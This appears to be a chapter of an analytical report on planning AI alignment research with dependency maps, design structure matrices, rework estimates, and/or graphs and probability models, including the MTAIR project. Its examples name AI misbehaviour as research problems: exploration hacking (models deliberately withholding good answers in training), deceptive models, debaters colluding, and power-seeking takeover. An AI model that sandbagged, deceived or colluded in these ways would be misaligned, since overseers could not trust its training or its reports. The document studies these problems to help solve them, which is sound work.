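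Sahney, Banwet and Karunes (2010) studied quality in Indian education and found that every item fell into the "linkage" group, which has high driving power and high dependence. In *A research note on the article of "Quality framework in education"*, Roshani, Owlia and Abooie (2018) used a counterexample to show that the study's matrix lacked some indirect links. They followed Warfield's procedure to build a consistent matrix, which separated the items into three groups with different priorities.

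The correction probably involved more than filling in the missing links. Adding links to a matrix can raise an item's driving power and dependence but never lower them, so items that already scored high on both would have stayed where they were. Either other entries changed too, or the original chart was wrong for another reason. The case is still a good warning, because readers might accept the original result, in which everything affects everything, as a discovery about a complex subject.

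Software can prevent most of these errors. Ahmad's version runs in Microsoft Excel and, once people have entered their judgments, carries out every remaining step, including the drawing. But readers can check a published model only if it comes with the original judgments. Abbas, Mehdi and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the abstract knots in supply chains using interpretive structural modelling (ISM)*, reviewed 74 studies and called on researchers to share more critical details of how they reached their results. A published alignment map should include at least its matrix of direct links, since anyone can recompute the rest from it.

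### Fading influence and large blocks

A correct calculation can still mislead if the relation isn't transitive. Warfield and Cárdenas argue that aggravation is transitive. If A aggravates B, B aggravates C, and so on to E, then A makes all of them worse, and people who fix one problem at a time will keep failing. They say a problematique would have little significance if aggravation weren't transitive.

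The reachability matrix doesn't show how much aggravation spreads along a chain. If each link passes on half of the aggravation, a chain of four links passes on only about 6%, yet the matrix records it as a 1, the same as a direct link. Succedent scores therefore tend to overstate the influence of problems at the start of long chains. The printed Ford graph labels its arrows "significantly aggravates", which may have kept out some of the weakest links.

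"Needs" mostly avoids this fading, but uncertainty still builds up along a chain. G's need for T rests on four judgments. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. The matrix marks this need with a 1, just as it does "C needs G", which rests on one judgment.

The written reasons that Jena and colleagues collect in total ISM can help here. If a group had to explain in a sentence why stable behavior in deployment needs test models, it would have to go through the whole chain and might notice a weak step.

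Other variants replace yes-or-no links with numbers, so users must choose how to combine the numbers along a chain. If four links each have a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying them gives 0.24, while taking the weakest link gives 0.7. Multiplication suits an influence that fades along the chain, while the weakest-link rule suits requirements that are all about equally strict. The two rules can produce different rankings from the same judgments.

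Large blocks are a more serious difficulty, because ISM gives every problem in a block the same level, driving power and dependence, so it can't show how O, X and V differ. Small blocks are common and often informative. Warfield and Cárdenas write that most of the problematiques people have studied contain cycles, and they recommend treating the problems in a cycle as a unit, since solving one alone may achieve little. *A Variety of Problemmatiques* (Warfield, 2009) also notes how often cycles occur.

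But one block can easily include most of the map if people answer yes too readily. If each problem on a large map needed three others chosen at random, about 94% of the problems would end up in one block, by a standard result about random graphs. Real needs aren't random. Later work mostly needs earlier work, which keeps blocks smaller. A loose relation such as "influences" has no such direction, which may be one reason some studies find nearly everything in the "linkage" group.

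Warfield's original theory included a way to interpret large blocks. The group rates the strength of each link in a block, and the software draws only the links above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold breaks the block into smaller pieces, showing which problems have the closest ties. A team at the University of Dayton applied this method in 1976, but according to Warfield and Cárdenas, most later practitioners ignored the problem of interpreting large cycles.

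Rating the links takes extra work, since a block of ten problems can have up to 90 of them, and the choice of threshold is a judgment too. People also have to agree on what they are rating. If a group rated the strength of "V needs O" as two out of five, some members might mean that they doubt the link exists, and others that V needs only a rough version of O. The doubters should look for evidence about the link, while the others could start work on V now with existing oversight methods.

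## Finding problems that must be solved together with a design structure matrix

Interpretive structural modeling gives scalable oversight (O), exploration hacking (X) and verifying internals (V) identical scores, because each needs the other two. A team planning the work also needs to know where to start and roughly how much work it will repeat when early results change. Steward developed the design structure matrix (DSM) for loops like this, and engineers later added numbers to estimate the rework.

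### Putting the tasks in order

Partitioning a DSM means reordering its tasks, moving each row together with its column, so that the marks fall below the diagonal. A mark there means that a task needs a result from an earlier task, which will be ready in time, while a mark above the diagonal means that the result comes from a later task.

Roemer and Eppinger (2002), in *Tools For Innovation*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give a procedure that people can carry out by hand:

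1. Put a task with an empty row first, because it needs nothing. Cross out its row and column, and repeat until no empty rows remain.
2. Put a task with an empty column last, because none of the remaining tasks needs it. Cross out its row and column, and repeat.
3. Group whatever is left into coupled blocks.

On the eight-problem map, S, H and T go first. No other row is then empty, because V still depends on O, O on X, and X on V. C goes last, and crossing it out empties G's column, so G goes just before C. That leaves V, X and O, the same block that ISM produced. Any correct method would produce it, since Eppinger and colleagues note that there is only one way to group coupled tasks into blocks. Methods differ only in how they order the tasks within a block and the tasks that can run in parallel.

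The hand procedure can give misleading results on a larger map. If a task needs a result from one loop and supplies a result to another, its row and column never become empty, so it stays among the coupled tasks even though it isn't part of any loop. Software can avoid this by checking whether the tasks in each pair need each other.

*Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1997) illustrates partitioning with eight tasks in designing a camera. The designers first set the specifications and then settle on a design concept. After that, they can design the lens optics and then the lens housing. Meanwhile, they design the shutter, viewfinder, camera body and film mechanism, four tasks that form a coupled block. Designing the shutter, for example, requires information from the other three tasks.

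If *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are the times for the specifications, the concept, the optics and the housing, the project takes *a* + *b* + the longer of (*g* + *h*) and the time for the block. Ordinary planning methods can handle everything except the block, whose duration depends on how often the designers have to repeat their work. Eppinger and colleagues advise against treating the block as one large task, because this hides the hardest part of the project and rules out improving it.

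### Starting a block with an assumption

A team has to start a coupled block without all the information it needs. It temporarily ignores one or more marks so that it can put the tasks in order, a step Steward called tearing. For each ignored mark, or tear, the team assumes a result that doesn't exist yet. It then works through the loop, compares the real result with the assumption, and redoes any work the difference affects.

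One tear is enough for O, X and V, and there are three to choose from:

| Result the team assumes | Order of work | What it takes for granted at first |
|---|---|---|
| X | O, V, X | Models aren't avoiding good answers in training |
| V | X, O, V | Tools can show whether a model is holding back |
| O | V, X, O | People can tell which of the tools' findings to trust |

*Tearing a DSM*, a tutorial page, recommends making as few tears as possible and keeping them within the smallest blocks, because teams repeat inner loops most often. It adds that no optimal method exists. Neither rule helps choose among these three. Eppinger and colleagues suggest starting with the task whose missing information is fairly certain. They would call a dependency weak if the missing result matters little or people can predict it well, and strong if it matters a lot and could easily change.

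Alignment researchers make a tear whenever they assume a solution to one subproblem to start on another. In the debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues design O on the assumption that someone will solve X. This tear is risky by the test above, since the result matters a great deal and nobody can predict it. Buhl and colleagues "strongly expect" that solving X will take new techniques for examining a model's internals. Two of the six ideas they list clearly depend on such techniques. One would use explanations of the model's internals to judge why its training had stopped improving. The other would look for patterns in its weights suggesting that extra training data could raise its reward unusually far.

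Their safety case contained a second tear, because it relied on a debate protocol that was still unpublished when they wrote it. They thought the argument's structure was general enough to carry over to better protocols. If a team relies on only a few properties of the missing result, a tear leaves it with less to redo when the details change.

A failed assumption can also force researchers to redo work, as happened with debate. Obfuscated arguments undermined the earlier protocols, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to devise new rules and prove new guarantees, although they kept the basic idea of two models arguing before a judge.

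Failing to solve X would be worse, because developers couldn't rely on any model trained through debate. Work on stable behavior in deployment (G) and any safety case (C) built on debate would also lose much of their value.

Engineers accept a lot of rework to save time. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, cite earlier research in which rework used up to half of engineering capacity. They followed ten design decisions about a car's climate control system at a German manufacturer, interviewing about 40 engineers and managers over four months. They found it useful to separate how precise early information is from how likely it is to change. Suppose the people working on V expect their tool to find about 80% of planted aims, but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 50% to 90%. The people working on X would do better with the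 range than with the single estimate, because they can design for the whole range now and probably won't have to start again.

Instead of guessing and correcting, Terwiesch and colleagues also describe keeping several designs going until the missing result arrives. They recommend this when running several designs takes little work, or when waiting does little harm, but people have to know what the possible results are. If they don't, or if waiting does a lot of harm and rework takes little effort, it makes more sense to guess and correct. Guessing and correcting seems to suit research on O better because the possible solutions to X are still so vague, although nobody knows whether the rework will take little effort.

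### Calculating the rework

Smith and Eppinger estimate rework by replacing the marks in a coupled block with numbers, which gives a work transformation matrix. Each number is the share of the row's task that designers must redo after completing the column's task once. Here is their matrix for the camera:

| | Shutter | Viewfinder | Body | Film mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shutter** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
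| **Viewfinder** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Body** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Film mechanism** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the designers completely redesign the shutter, for example, they have to redo 30% of the viewfinder.

The model assumes that people work on all the tasks in every round. Each task starts with one unit of work, equal to its full original effort. The designers finish this work in the first round, but their results change one another's inputs. The viewfinder then needs 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9 units of rework, and the four tasks together need 2.8. This rework causes more rework, but the total left falls to 1.87 after the second round, then to 1.26 and 0.85 after the next two.

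Let *u*(*t*) be the list of work remaining on each task after *t* rounds, and let *A* be the matrix. Then

*u*(*t* + 1) = *A* *u*(*t*)

The total work *U* is the sum over all rounds, *u*(0) + *A* *u*(0) + *A*² *u*(0) and so on. Multiplying this sum by *A* gives the same sum without its first term, so *U* − *AU* = *u*(0). Therefore

*U* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *u*(0)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

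The sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of *A* is below 1 in size. For the camera, it is 0.674, so once the pattern has settled, each round has 0.674 times as much work as the one before. A value close to 1 means many rounds of rework. If it is above 1, each round eventually creates more work than it finishes, and the design is never completed. Smith and Eppinger take this to mean that the specifications have no feasible solution or that the designers won't compromise. They suggest abandoning such a project or changing its specifications.

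The camera block takes 12.5 units of work, compared with 4 if nobody had to redo anything. The viewfinder takes the most, at 3.76, followed by the body at 3.60, the shutter at 2.81 and the film mechanism at 2.38.

Smith and Eppinger rank tasks by how much work they accumulate. The same matrix also gives the amount of work each task causes, which ranks the tasks quite differently. The first unit of work on the film mechanism leads to 3.97 units across the whole block, including that first unit, which is the most of any task. The figure for the viewfinder is only 2.66. A manager who looked only at accumulated work would pay the least attention to the film mechanism, even though changes to it disrupt the other tasks most.

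### Rework among O, X and V

Nobody has measured rework rates for alignment research, so the three rates below are invented. Each time researchers finish X, they must redo 50% of O. Each time they finish V, they must redo 80% of X, and each time they finish O, they must redo 40% of V.

| | O | X | V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rework after round 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
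| Rework after round 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Rework after round 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| **Total work on the problem** | 2.26 | 2.52 | 1.90 | 6.69 |
| **Total work set off by its first unit** | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.62 | 6.69 |

A change that goes all the way around the loop is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the remaining work falls to 16% of its previous amount every three rounds. The largest eigenvalue is the cube root of 0.16, or about 0.54. Because this is less than 1, the work eventually ends, but it takes 6.69 units in total, more than twice the original three.

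The bottom row comes from following one unit of work around the loop. One unit on V causes 0.8 units on X, which cause 0.4 on O, which cause 0.16 on V. The first trip therefore takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 units, and later trips bring the total to 2.62.

Either X or V could reasonably be called the bottleneck, depending on whether we define it by the work a problem accumulates or the work it causes. X accumulates the most work, so extra researchers would have the most to do there. Changes to V create the most work for everyone else, so the people working on V should test their tools thoroughly before others build on them.

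The bottom row also shows how much rework each tear causes. Suppose the teams work one after another, starting with O and assuming a result for X. After three units of original work, they learn the actual result for X. They then face 1.02 units of rework, the work that X's first unit causes beyond itself. Assuming a result for O causes 1.05 units of rework, and assuming one for V causes 1.62. Starting all three at once requires all three assumptions, so it causes the sum of these amounts, 3.69 units.

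Starting everything at once may still be worth the extra work if researchers are worried about the pace of AI progress. If each unit takes a year, working in sequence from O takes about 4.0 years. Working in parallel takes about 2.6 years if each round lasts as long as its longest task. The parallel plan takes two-thirds more work but finishes about 17 months sooner.

These figures don't account for differences in the size of the three problems. If the original work on V took three times as long as that on O or X, V would have the most total work despite having the smallest share of rework. Smith and Eppinger therefore multiply each total by the task's original duration.

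The averages can also hide the risk of losing all the work on a task. Roemer and Eppinger distinguish the chance of having to repeat a task from the share of it that has to be repeated. A rate of 0.5 could mean that researchers will certainly have to revise half of O, or that there is an even chance they will have to discard all of it. The second seems closer to what happens when a research assumption fails, and a plan that allows only for average rework would not prepare researchers for it.

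### The brake-system study at General Motors

Smith and Eppinger tested their model on car brakes, a mature technology that General Motors' engineers had redesigned many times. An earlier study had mapped more than 100 design parameters, such as rotor width and pedal force, by asking engineers which parameters they had to know before setting each one. Partitioning put 28 of these in one coupled block.

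Smith and Eppinger then spent several months doing fieldwork at the company's brake-design facility, where they talked to engineers and managers and read internal documents. They asked the engineers why they needed each piece of information and how important it was. From the answers, they rated each link strong (0.5), medium (0.25) or weak (0.05). They did not record how long each task took.

Before the analysis, the engineers thought that noise, pulsation and wear controlled how often they had to repeat the design. The matrix pointed to two groups of parameters. The larger group concerned stopping distance. The vehicle's deceleration rate needed 7.2 times its original work and the required pedal force 5.9 times, compared with an average of 2.7 for the whole block. The second group concerned overheating and cooling, and its main parameters, including rotor width and airflow around the wheel,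 needed between 2.5 and 3.4 times their original work. Smith and Eppinger connected this group to noise, pulsation and wear.

Stopping distance created more rework but was not the bottleneck. General Motors already had a simulation that predicted stopping performance well, so engineers could repeat that part of the design quickly. They had few such tools for heat and relied mostly on slow laboratory or road tests. Smith and Eppinger report that the study led the brake group to launch a substantial research effort to build better models of heat. The matrix had identified the loops, but people also needed to know how long each repetition took to tell which loop held up the project.

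Alignment may have a similar pattern. Researchers could repeat a loop many times with little delay if each pass takes an afternoon of tests on small models, but even a few passes could cause a long delay if each one needs a full training run.

The results did not depend much on the exact numbers, since raising the value of a strong link from 0.5 to 0.6 made no significant difference to the groups. The paper reports that General Motors started the new research, but not that it designed brakes faster afterwards, and the company helped to fund the study. The engineers' reaction is perhaps better evidence that the map was useful. Eppinger and colleagues report that many engineers asked for copies while the matrix was still being built, because nobody had drawn the whole process before. That version contained only marks, so at least some of the benefit came before anyone had estimated a rework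 rate.

### Whether the model suits alignment research

The model assumes that people know the tasks and the links between them, and that these don't change during the project. Smith and Eppinger consider this reasonable for a company working in a familiar area, but less so for a completely new or rapidly evolving technology. Alignment research deals with both kinds of technology. Smith and Eppinger leave open whether an organization can reliably fill in the matrix for an unfamiliar problem, though they expect it would learn something by trying.

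The brake engineers could estimate rework because they had worked through their loop many times, but nobody has yet worked all the way through the loop of O, X and V. In *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity*, Schlick and Demissie (2011) show how to estimate rates by fitting the model to records of how much work remained on each task, instead of asking for opinions. They tested this in a small German company. Alignment groups could start keeping such records, for example by counting the open issues in each problem every month. But the count would rise whenever researchers discovered a new difficulty, which happens often in a young field and may have nothing to do with rework.

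Small errors in the rates can greatly change the total. If all three invented rates were 50% higher, the work would rise from 6.69 units to 16.6. If they were 85% higher, the work would never end. Huberman and Wilkinson (2005), in *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics*, discuss a matrix for designing a car's interior in which raising every entry by 15% would also make the work endless. They also let the rates vary randomly from one round to the next. When the variation was large enough, some projects took far longer than the average, and the risk was greatest for projects that were already converging slowly.

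The model also assumes that everyone sees the latest results after every round. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) studied projects in which a central team passed on results only at intervals. Progress repeatedly reversed because the other teams finished work based on old information and then had to reopen it. Alignment groups that learn of one another's results mainly through papers could have the same problem. The number of solved problems would then be a poor guide to how close the whole block was to completion.

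The model would be too pessimistic when one task saves work on another, because Smith and Eppinger only allow tasks to create work for each other. In research, a result from V might show people working on X which ideas to drop. Huberman and Wilkinson allow negative entries to represent such savings, but these would be no easier to estimate for alignment than positive ones.

### What is left when nobody knows the rates

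The block itself doesn't depend on the rates. If the links are right, nobody can finish O, X or V alone, so it would be a mistake to fund one and postpone the other two until the first is done.

Without the rates, the three problems look the same, because each has one link coming in from the block and one going out. The ranking in the example came entirely from the invented numbers. If 0.5 and 0.8 changed places, O would accumulate the most work and X would cause the most.

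A rough ranking of the links is enough, however, to show which problem causes the most rework. Suppose researchers agree only that V's effect on X is the strongest of the three and O's effect on V is the weakest. V then causes the most rework, whatever the exact rates, as long as the work converges. The ranking doesn't determine which problem accumulates the most rework. X receives the strongest effect, but if the rates are 0.8 for V's effect on X, 0.75 for X's effect on O, and 0.1 for O's effect on V, the total work is 2.5 units for O and 2.0 for X.

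Removing any one of the three links would end the loop, whatever the rates. Eppinger and colleagues describe two companies that handled such a loop differently while designing nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. One designed the casing, wiring and optics together, which took five to ten iterations and up to six months. The other left the wiring untidy in its first prototype and finished the design in two iterations over a few weeks. It tidied the wiring for the second prototype and eventually achieved better quality. This worked partly because the wiring had little effect on the other two tasks, and because the casing and optics designers already knew the basic constraints it would impose.

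V's dependence on O is probably the link most like the wiring. It exists because tools for reading internals produce more findings than people can check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, proposes that automated tools produce explanations in bulk while people check a sample and any cases flagged by other tests. It also suggests trying the tools on examples that people have already explained. If these checks were enough to make the findings reliable, V would no longer depend on O, and researchers could work through V, X and O in that order without a tear.

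Sampling reduces the number of explanations people have to check, but they still have to be able to tell whether each one is right. If advanced models compute things that people can't follow even one at a time, people would need the same help to check a sample as to check every explanation, and V would still depend on O.

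## Adding alternative routes and chances of success

Interpretive structural modeling and the design structure matrix both treat every link as a requirement, so neither can show that researchers have a choice between two routes, as they often do. On the eight-problem map, dealing with exploration hacking (X) needs tools for verifying internals (V), but UK AISI thinks learning theory (L) might give the same assurance. If L is added to the map, marking both V and L in row X will make X seem to need both, while marking neither will make it seem to need nothing.

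Both methods also leave out how likely researchers are to solve each problem. Two problems can be equally necessary even if one is nearly solved and the other may be hopeless, and a funder would want to treat them differently.

### Recording a choice

An and/or graph has two kinds of junction. At an "and" junction, a problem needs everything below it, as on the earlier maps. At an "or" junction, it needs only one of the things below it. Suppose that people can check V's findings by sampling, so that V no longer needs scalable oversight (O) and the map has no loop. With L added, the part of the graph under X looks like this:

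```
X  Exploration hacking
|
+-- needs ANY ONE of:
      |
      +-- V  Verifying internals
      |     |
      |     +-- needs T  Test models
      |
      +-- L  Learning theory
```

The safety case (C) now has two complete routes. One uses all eight of the original problems, and the other uses L in place of V and T.

Safety engineers usually approach such graphs from the other side, by asking which failures would block every route. A cut set is a set of problems that blocks the goal if all of them fail. It is minimal if every problem in it matters, so that solving any one of them would reopen a route. To find the minimal cut sets here, start with what success requires:

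S and H and X and O and G and C and ((V and T) or L)

The bracket fails only if L fails and at least one of V and T fails too. Every other problem blocks the goal by itself.

| Map | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Without L | {S}, {H}, {T}, {V}, {X}, {O}, {G}, {C} |
| With L | {S}, {H}, {X}, {O}, {G}, {C}, {V, L}, {T, L} |

A problem is load-bearing exactly when it forms a minimal cut set on its own. After L is added, V and T are no longer load-bearing, and L isn't either. If researchers later gave up on V, L would become load-bearing, because the only remaining route would run through it.

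An alternative near the top of a graph has a much larger effect than one near the bottom. Suppose people had two entirely separate plans for reaching the goal, each with eight necessary problems. There would be 64 minimal cut sets, each containing one problem from each plan, so failing to solve any single problem would not block the goal.

### Chances when everything is necessary

Suppose that researchers have the chances below of solving each problem in time, once they have everything it needs. The numbers are invented, and the outcomes are independent. Without L, the safety case succeeds only if all eight problems do, so its chance of success is the product of the eight numbers:

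0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.013

If extra work adds 0.1 to a problem's chance *p*, it multiplies this product by (*p* + 0.1)/*p*.

| Problem | Chance | Driving power without the loop | Rise in overall success from adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V** Verifying internals | 0.3 | 5 | 33% |
| **H** Human error | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| **X** Exploration hacking | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| **S** Goal specification | 0.6 | 4 | 17% |
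| **O** Scalable oversight | 0.6 | 3 | 17% |
| **G** Stable behavior | 0.6 | 2 | 17% |
| **T** Test models | 0.9 | 6 | 11% |
| **C** Safety case | 0.9 | 1 | 11% |

This ranking puts the problem least likely to be solved first. A problem's place in the graph makes no difference, because multiplying the chances in any order gives the same product. Test models (T) have the highest driving power and the safety case has the lowest, but improving either one helps equally little.

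The calculation works only because the map has no loop. If V, X and O still formed a coupled block, a planner would have to assign the whole block a single chance of success.

The ranking also assumes that adding 0.1 takes the same amount of work for every problem, which is doubtful. Raising T from 0.9 to 1.0 means removing every remaining way to fail, while V might go from 0.3 to 0.4 with one good idea, or might not rise however many people work on it. Suppose instead that a given amount of work removes a tenth of each problem's chance of failure. V then gains 23%, H and X gain 10%, and T and C gain about 1%. If the same work raised every chance by a tenth of its current value, all eight problems would tie. So deciding where extra people should go also requires an estimate of what they would achieve on each problem.

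Splitting a problem can distort the result too. If O becomes five parts and people give each part the original 0.6, the chance of completing O drops to about 0.08. To keep it at 0.6, each part needs a chance of about 0.9. People who estimate the parts one at a time may not notice how unlikely they have made O look.

### Chances when there is another way

Now let L have a chance of 0.2. V and T both succeed with a chance of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. X lacks what it needs only if this route and L both fail, so the chance that X gets what it needs is

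1 − (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.416

Replacing 0.27 with 0.416 in the product raises the safety case's chance from 0.013 to 0.020. It also changes which problem most deserves extra work:

| Chance of L | Chance of the safety case | Rise from adding 0.1 to V | Rise from adding 0.1 to H or X | Rise from adding 0.1 to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 17% | 20% | 18% |
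| 0.5 | 0.031 | 7% | 20% | 11% |

V falls behind H and X once L's chance of success exceeds about 0.15, because in some of the cases where V succeeds, L would have worked anyway. So a fairly unlikely alternative is enough to move V out of first place. H and X keep their 20% because every route still depends on them.

The most likely point of failure may not be load-bearing. Setting aside anything V and L have in common, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the chance that H fails is 0.5. Someone who looked only for single-member cut sets would miss the combination most likely to stop the project on this map.

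### Outcomes that go together

V and L probably share some causes of failure. If training produces models whose aims have no simple form, tools for reading internals and theories of training could both fail. V and L could also succeed for a shared reason, such as better AI research assistants.

For example, suppose H and X each have a 0.5 chance of success, but both depend on whether alignment is easy or hard, and the two cases are equally likely. If alignment is easy, each has a 0.8 chance, and if it is hard, each has a 0.2 chance.

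| | Independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A common cause thus raises a plan's chance of success when the plan needs both results and lowers it when either result is enough. The product of 0.013 is too low if the eight problems tend to be solved together, and the benefit of L is overestimated if L tends to fail along with V. If L succeeded only when V and T both did, the safety case's chance would stay at 0.013, even though the graph showed two routes.

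*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail 10% of the time, which is no safer than having one safeguard.

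"Finding bottlenecks in AI alignment research with dependency maps" then compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor share almost all their weaknesses. All three use the same standard training process and depend on work being easier to judge than to do. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, complement each other better. Debate might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Collusion doesn't affect representation engineering, but that technique might fail if the model became deceptive early in training. Nearly every technique is vulnerable if models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

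These judgments are theoretical, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. Still, they suggest that counting separate research programs is a poor way to count alternatives. The same two lines of work can also be related in different ways. In the debate safety case, debate depends on knowledge of internals, while Dung and Mai treat that knowledge as a backup in case debate fails. A failure to understand internals would block the safety case, but in Dung and Mai's account it would remove only one of two backups.

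When every problem must be solved, a group can account for common causes by estimating the chance of solving each one, assuming that the problems already considered have been solved. Multiplying these estimates is valid whether or not the outcomes are independent. However, people have to keep the condition in mind, and "how likely is G if all the rest has gone well?" is harder to answer than "how likely is G?"

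### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The most ambitious attempt to combine alternatives and probabilities in a map of AI risk started from a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram shows the disputed claims behind different views of alignment. For example, someone who doubts that current machine learning techniques will scale to human-level AI has a reason to prefer foundational research to experiments on today's systems. The arrows stand for evidence or loose relations like this one, not logical implications. The diagram leaves out important premises that few people in the field disputed, so it shows where researchers disagree more than what they need to do.

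The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend the diagram and add numbers to it. Its 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, covers routes to highly capable AI, the speed of progress, safety research and ways people might lose control. The team used Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that learning about A changes the probability of B. A need not cause B or be necessary for it. An influence diagram can therefore include weaker relations than a dependency map can, but its arrows don't directly show which problems must be solved.

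The top level of MTAIR's model joins two routes to avoiding a misaligned system with an "or". People could align the system in advance, or they could correct its course as they go, for instance because it accepts correction. If both routes are possible, neither is necessary. The team thought that most people in the AI safety community considered alignment in advance necessary, so part of the disagreement about priorities may be about whether the second route exists.

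The part of the model about safety research shows how quickly the structure becomes difficult. One agenda it covers is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants and then trains a stronger assistant on the combined results. For the agenda to succeed, three things must all be true:

- The research finishes before highly capable AI arrives.
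- The resulting systems can compete with others on training cost, running cost and ability.
- Any model that does as well as possible on the training objective is at least trying to do what people want.

Success in this agenda would then make systems easier to correct, which would strengthen the "correct as you go" route. The two routes at the top of the model could therefore both depend on this agenda, and its failure might weaken both.

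Research on reading AI models' internals posed a different problem because it could support several agendas, while the team's model gave each agenda its own largely separate path and had no natural place for something they all use. A dependency map records this kind of shared need easily. For a third agenda, foundational work on the theory of reliable agents, the team couldn't establish what supporters and critics actually disagreed about. The team said this part of the model was much less finished than the rest, partly because researchers had often not explained how their work was supposed to reduce risk.

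### How far the numbers got

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and then run the model many times with values drawn from their answers. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why the team did not start there. Experts would have to agree on what the terms in the questions meant, and many of those terms were in dispute. People who were not already worried about a risk might be unable to answer questions about it, which would bias the results toward those who were. The team also didn't know whether researchers or general forecasters would make better predictions.

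The team therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. Participants sort cards labeled with terms such as "alignment" or "takeoff" into groups and explain their choices while a facilitator asks questions. At the time, the team had tried this only among its own members and had not worked out how to summarize the results. It accepted that the map of concepts might be more valuable than any numbers.

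The project did later put numbers into a much smaller model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) builds Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI in Analytica. The argument multiplies the chances of six claims, from the feasibility of advanced planning systems to the destruction of humanity's prospects after a takeover. The chances came from reviews of Carlsmith's report that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned, so the project didn't have to collect its own. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. Because the answers varied so much, the model also fits a curve to them, which implies that about one expert in ten would put the chance above 17%.

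A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the division into six claims. Research fellows who later discussed the model at a workshop had similar objections. Several wanted to split the claim about the difficulty of alignment in two, since some developers might build aligned systems while reckless competitors built misaligned ones. Assigning different probabilities to the six claims would not express either objection.

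The model's builders hope that explicit assumptions will make disagreements easier to settle. They cite a long dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan. However, that dispute had a definite set of options to compare, and the parties could agree on basic definitions, such as what an oil platform was.

It is also unclear whether combining many small estimates is more accurate than making one large one. A critic of a separate model of cyber risk from AI suspected that experts would do better if someone described the AI system and asked them for the annual risk directly. Krys replied that experts in the team's workshops had preferred narrower questions, but acknowledged that the approach also depends on combining the answers reliably. The experts' preference doesn't show that they answer narrower questions more accurately, and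 for alignment nobody has outcomes to check either kind of answer against.

### Building the models automatically

Building one of these models by hand takes dozens of expert-hours, according to *The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, the opening chapter of Valentin Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). Meyer uses language models to do the work. They first turn a written argument into an outline of claims and the links between them, then add probabilities to make a Bayesian network. This is a loop-free graph in which each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the items it directly depends on. An and/or graph is a simple case, in which X's table would have 0 where V and L both fail and 0.5 everywhere else. A Bayesian network could also give X a higher chance when both succeed.

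*The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports structural F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-organized arguments. The system performed about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. The probabilities it extracted were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases, and it worked 50 to 100 times faster than a person.

An error of 0.15 matters a great deal once the chances are multiplied. If all eight chances in the example were 0.15 too high, the true chance of the safety case would be about 0.001 instead of 0.013. If only V were wrong and should have been 0.45, adding 0.1 to it would raise the chance of the safety case by 22%, barely more than adding 0.1 to H or X. The extracted structure may be more useful than the numbers. Meyer observes in the chapter *Discussion* that when the system can't tell whether one claim supports another or is merely related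 to it, the source is often unclear about this too. Alignment researchers could use such failures to find arguments whose authors need to explain what depends on what.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the structure

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which problems the model should include, how they connect, and whether a junction is an "and" or an "or". People tend to discuss the numbers because anyone can see and change them. In the example, leaving out L had the same effect on overall success as setting V at 0.30 when it should have been 0.46. A group could spend a long time refining its estimate of V and still have the larger error of leaving out L.

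Adding ranges to the numbers can also mislead people. Suppose someone thinks H's chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and thinks the same about X. The chance of solving both is then 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. The average is 0.25, the same as if each chance were simply 0.5, but the median is only 0.09. Similarly, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows that making the six numbers in Carlsmith's estimate more uncertain lowers the median chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly changes. The average is the right figure for most decisions, so the lower median doesn't mean the risk is lower.

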